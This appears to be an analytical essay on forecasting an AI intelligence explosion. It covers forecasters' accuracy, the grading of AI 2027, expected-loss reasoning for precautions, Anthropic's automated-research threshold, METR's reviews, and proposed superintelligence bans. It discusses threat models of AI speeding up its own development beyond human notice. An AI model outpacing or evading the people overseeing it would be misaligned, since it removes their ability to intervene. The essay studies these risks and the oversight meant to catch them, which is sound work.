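The panel has become more impressed by AI since the summer of 2025. The experts most often compare its likely impact by 2040 to electricity's, and they now give an 11 per cent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. That is probably the closest figure in the survey to a probability for an intelligence explosion, though AI could have that much impact without one.

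The institute also had to correct its description of an earlier result. It had reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would later choose that scenario as the best match. Someone certain that progress would be moderate should still have answered 23 per cent if they thought that share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising the wording.

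### How accurate forecasters have been

For a long time, most predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed past predictions, including 95 that gave a date. More than a third of the 95 put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever year that was. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 fits this pattern. Experts' predictions also looked much like those of non-experts, and much like the ones that had already failed. The reviewers were not surprised, because people develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and these forecasters usually had to wait decades.

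More recently, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did it in July 2025. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

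In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the same pattern over the past 18 months. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

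Todd's title is slightly too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another survey, which predicted a best score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 81 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in that survey were about right across all its benchmarks, but expected much less revenue than AI companies earned. Todd also points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The errors are clearest in mathematics and revenue.

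Underestimates still seem to be common. In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts predicted a median of 3.4 hours by the end of the year for METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, but the horizon will reach that length in early 2027 if it doubles every seven months, which was METR's older and slower trend.

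#### What a good record is worth

The tournament gives little reason to think we could find a reliable probability for an explosion by adopting the estimates of the people who have predicted AI best so far. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the 38 questions with known answers and how dangerous they thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as everyone else did.

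The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Extending trends can be very accurate for years and still give no warning when a trend changes, as it would in an intelligence explosion or in the sudden slowdown that sceptics expect.

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best individual forecasting records. In 2021 he published an essay describing the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, later his co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. That is impressive, even though many people make predictions and we mostly remember the successful ones. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how AI companies work and what they will try next, but weaker evidence that he can predict what happens once machines do all the research, since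 nobody has been able to practise predicting that.

Forecasters could practise on the earlier stages of an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who repeatedly and accurately predicted how much each new model would speed up research would deserve more trust about the next model and, to a lesser extent, the one after that.

### *AI 2027* and its scorers

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. AI takes over coding early in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. These two estimates are consistent. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, every other year less, and most of the remaining probability to the 2030s, then 2027 is the most likely year but will probably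 pass without superintelligence.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timing research behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did.

In February 2026 the authors compared their scenario with what had happened, and Todd added a figure for September:

| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
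| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress was going at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Some of the predictions without numbers were very easy to get right, and the authors admit that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published *AI 2027*.

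The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors preferred to average across categories, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58 to 66 per cent. Their choice seems reasonable, since the hard part is predicting what models can do with a given amount of computing power.

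People can also disagree about what the scenario predicted. Its published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66 per cent of the expected pace when compared with that graph, but at 104 per cent when compared with a corrected version from the same model.

A commenter at the AI Futures Project blog gave the coding benchmark SWE-bench little weight because some models had probably seen the solutions during training. Such leaks make the slow rise in scores less informative, because the benchmark was no longer measuring ability well. The commenter also cited METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, which suggests that AI is less capable than its scores imply.

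The score has risen since February. A note added in July to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

By late 2026, a single figure for the pace of AI progress had become rather misleading, because one measure was behind the scenario and another was possibly ahead of it. The underlying model implied that an AI on the scenario's schedule would have an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach about six hours by then. Even if it doubles every four months, it would reach 120 hours almost a year and a half late. But if METR is right about how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic, the speed-up is five months ahead of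 the scenario. An explosion depends more directly on the speed-up than on the time horizon, but the speed-up is also much harder to measure.

#### The November revision

METR's assessment led Eli Lifland and his colleagues to expect advanced AI much sooner. In August, Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was January 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a harder milestone by the end of 2027, namely AI so good at research that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than give it up. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

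They calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. With a result this unexpected, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. After seeing the report, someone who began at 4 per cent should put the chance that the speed-up is real at only 20 per cent.

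Lifland and colleagues had good reasons to distrust their model, and METR saw evidence that the team had not seen. The team also tried simpler methods, one of which assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace without accelerating further, and still reached the new milestone by the end of 2027. But their fastest estimate, with a median of February 2027, assumes that the 1.7-fold speed-up is real. METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by only 1.3 times in total, with AI causing only part of that.

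The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the authors want companies and governments to do that. The forecast will be easy to check in 2028 unless they succeed, in which case we may still not know whether it was right.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade or more away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason, although research ideas are much harder to check than proofs.

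Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable, is more cautious. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil gives such an explosion a 20 per cent chance, which is high enough to take seriously. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it was not would raise Erdil's estimate to 50 per cent, about the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for a similar level of AI a year earlier. Erdil and Lifland's group disagree much more about dates than about whether the possibility deserves serious attention.

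## How much evidence a decision needs

Erdil gives such an explosion a 20 per cent chance of happening before 2029. That is too low for him to believe it will happen, but a government that shared his estimate would have good reason to investigate and make some plans. Deciding whether to also forbid companies to do certain research would be harder.

American law requires stronger evidence for more serious decisions. A police officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to arrest them, and a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The standard rises because a mistake harms the suspect more at each stage.

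The evidence we need for claims about future AI also depends on the decision. To believe that an intelligence explosion will happen, we should think it clearly more likely than not. To study it, we need only a non-negligible chance that it will happen and some prospect of learning something. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to wreck civilisation, though very few expect one to hit the Earth this century. Preparing usually costs more than studying, so we also need some reason to think that the preparations would work. Restricting what people do requires the most evidence, because the people it burdens may reasonably reject the argument for it.

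### Expected loss

The *expected loss* from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. By this measure, a precaution is worth taking if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule for AI companies would cost $100 million and remove a hundredth of the risk. A long pause in AI development would cost $2 trillion and remove half of the risk.

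| Chance of catastrophe without precautions | Loss the reporting rule prevents, on average | Loss the pause prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 per cent | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 20 per cent | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| 50 per cent | $50 billion | $2.5 trillion |

The reporting rule is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent, and the pause is worth adopting only if it is above 40 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should therefore both support the rule and oppose the pause.

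These are chances of a catastrophe, not of an explosion. Someone who gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance and thinks one explosion in ten would end in catastrophe should put the risk of catastrophe from an explosion at 2 per cent.

The calculation also depends on how much a precaution would change the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so it isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in this view, but he is right about the arithmetic, because money spent trying to reduce a 20 per cent risk would be wasted if nobody could reduce it.

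### When the imagined loss is large enough

Now change only the size of the loss. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. If we apply that figure to all 8 billion people, human extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, and the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. The evidence about AI is the same as before. (The figure is also hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so it is hardly a sum that anyone could pay.)

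Counting future generations raises the loss much further. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, a policy with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives on average. It would therefore seem justified even if it was certain to kill 9,000 people, although nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from no chance at all.

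Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

If we ignore every probability below a cut-off, we can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. If a country has 10,000 laboratories and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus, a regulator who used Buffon's cut-off would ignore every one of them, although the chance of at least one release is nearly 10 per cent.

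Capping the loss also defeats the mugger, because past a certain point he can't improve his offer. But it is hard to decide where to put the cap. If we set the cap at a billion deaths, we have no reason to prefer a disaster that kills a billion people to one that kills everybody.

Another remedy is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. If the probability we assign to the promise falls as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. But a strict version of this rule would have led people to dismiss the physicists who correctly warned in 1939 that a single bomb might destroy a city, because such a bomb would have to be thousands of times more powerful than any then known.

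Some people appeal instead to the *precautionary principle*, which in its strong form says that we should prevent a possible catastrophe even without good evidence that it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions also have dangers, so the principle can forbid both acting and failing to act. For example, a ban on AI research might prevent a disaster, but it might also cause one by leaving the research to a less careful developer.

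None of these remedies works perfectly, but we don't really need them to decide whether to take precautions against an intelligence explosion. On the priors that seemed defensible earlier, its probability is at least a few per cent, and people routinely guard against risks of that size. Arguing that we must act even if the chance is one in a billion replaces this good argument with a bad one.

### Whether policy should wait for better evidence

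In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone knows the probability of AI causing human extinction well enough to use it. An insurer can estimate risk by counting past car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the laws of physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened.

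They add that a liberal state should not justify limits on people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. This eightfold gap would not change either decision in the example above. If the loss is $10 trillion, both figures support the reporting rule but not the pause. If it is $80,000 trillion, both figures support the rule and the pause. Unreliable estimates can therefore be good enough for some decisions. The example assumed that a pause would halve the risk, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the effect of a pause is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

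A government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it, because deciding against a pause means acting as if the risk is too low to justify one. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about freedom is stronger, because it explains why the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict people.

But critics of new rules can abuse that burden. In 1954 American tobacco companies told the public there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and kept asking for more evidence for decades. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI could delay necessary rules in the same way. The evidence we have depends on what researchers chose to study and what companies chose to disclose, so a risk may look unproven because nobody with access has looked for it.

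They therefore recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals for regulation include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The two sides would disagree about a costly restriction whose supporters say that proof will come too late.

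The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma much worse, because the faster AI improved, the less time there would be between clear evidence and serious harm.

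### The objection that it is a distraction

Other critics object mainly that taking such scenarios seriously uses up attention. Nordmann objected to speculative ethics in general on these grounds. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) complained about the focus on radical outcomes. Its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and suggested that scientists explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. They did support more research into checking how complex systems behave.

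Swoboda and colleagues examine the modern version of the objection, which has appeared in a *Nature* editorial and in a blog post by Thorstad, among other places. According to this objection, talk of existential risk does four things that draw attention away from present harms such as biased software and false information:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
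- It helps companies direct public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries have long been influential, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

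They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. But they conclude that the objection is largely unsupported.

The conclusion seems right for the period they studied, though much of the evidence on public attention comes from a single 2023 analysis. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The objection is about how people should divide their time between an explosion and other problems, not about how likely an explosion is.

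### Anthropic's threshold

A company or government can avoid some arguments about evidence by deciding in advance which measurement will lead to which action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, does this for AI that automates AI research. The company counts its threshold as met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
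2. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The doubled rate must also be twice what the company would expect without AI's help.

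Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

The policy requires less evidence than a scientist would want before believing that AI caused the doubling. It is enough that Anthropic *expects* the faster pace and that AI is a *plausible* cause. That is sensible for a warning threshold, especially since the planned response is fairly mild and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish its findings.

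Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as a whole go well beyond its own commitments. They include security strong enough to resist the most capable attackers and a strong argument that AI models do not have dangerous goals, but Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Before February 2026, it promised in its policy to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument.

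#### What the outside reviews found

METR has reviewed how Anthropic applies these rules. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

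METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. If it had had only the company's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A company's conclusion about a risk can be correct even when its report doesn't adequately support it, but outsiders who have only the report can't tell whether it is.

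The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

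On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's measurements of Anthropic's faster pace that the company had now crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the same four days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amendment to the documents for the company's share sale, and found no separate one on its website. Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It did not say which future models it meant or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

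Acting on an expectation is reasonable when the measurements come late. A benchmark score shows how fast research was going when people built the model, which may have been months earlier. In the same documents, Anthropic admitted that it had not identified a significant past acceleration until afterwards.

That admission also weakens a popular argument for waiting, which is that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raising this argument in 2016, though he has since become more worried. People can intervene only at a point they recognise, and the company with the best view of its own research has already failed to recognise one such point.

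At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it would do much less to slow an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop runs inside the company, where a model can speed up research without being released.

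#### What better data would be worth

A more basic weakness of the threshold is that Anthropic wrote it, makes most of the measurements and decides whether it has met it. METR could check some of this, but the public can't, because of the redactions. The data that Cunningham and colleagues want on algorithms, research spending and AI's contribution would help. They chose measures they think all AI companies could feasibly share.

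The earlier example shows roughly what such data could be worth. Suppose a government puts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 20 per cent. The pause is then too expensive, and the expected loss without it is $2 trillion. If the government could find out in advance whether the catastrophe was coming, it would pause only when it was. It would then pay $2 trillion for the pause and lose $5 trillion on average, instead of $10 trillion. Its expected loss would fall to $1.4 trillion, so the information would be worth $600 billion. Real data would be much less conclusive, but publishing them would also cost far less than $600 billion.

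Companies have a reason to object, since details of their research could help competitors catch up and make the race faster. They could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence, or publish growth rates without revealing their methods.

### The pioneers' warning and proposed bans

In September 2026, prominent AI researchers and policy experts published a white paper warning that AI's growing ability to automate its own development could lead to an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. In one of their scenarios, a year's progress takes weeks. They estimate that once AI does research as well as experts, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top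 researchers.

The authors also say an explosion is far from certain, because computing power could run short, returns could diminish, some research could resist automation, or training runs could take too long. These are the main doubts sceptics raise. Naam had published his own case against an imminent explosion a day earlier, and he disagrees with the authors mainly about how strong the feedback is.

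Other critics distrust the people making the argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued in 2023 that people who invest in AI companies while warning about extinction were diverting attention from the harm those companies do. Several of the white paper's authors work for such companies. That gives readers a reason to check the argument, but it is weaker evidence that the argument is wrong, particularly since these authors ask for closer supervision of their own employers.

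They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, and to slow or pause it if necessary. They also suggest mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and safety requirements for tests of powerful systems. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if an explosion were fairly unlikely. Governments need less evidence to create the power to pause than to use it, and a government that waited for strong evidence before creating it might be too late.

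Some American politicians want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that existing systems already have those traits. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

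People would probably lose less under the narrower ban, since they could keep using the AI they already have. But its effect would depend on which definition of recursive self-improvement Congress chose. The broad definition only requires AI to help, so the ban would apply to every leading laboratory and to programmers who use AI to write ordinary training code. Anthropic's strict definition requires full autonomy, so a company could comply by keeping a few people involved, even if its AI was improving faster every month.

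Congress could instead limit how much AI may speed up a company's progress, which is closer to what people fear. A regulator would then have to measure the speed-up and show that AI had caused it. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. This uncertainty justifies collecting better data, but a company facing a large fine for exceeding a factor of 2 would have a strong defence, because it could cite a method with a lower estimate.
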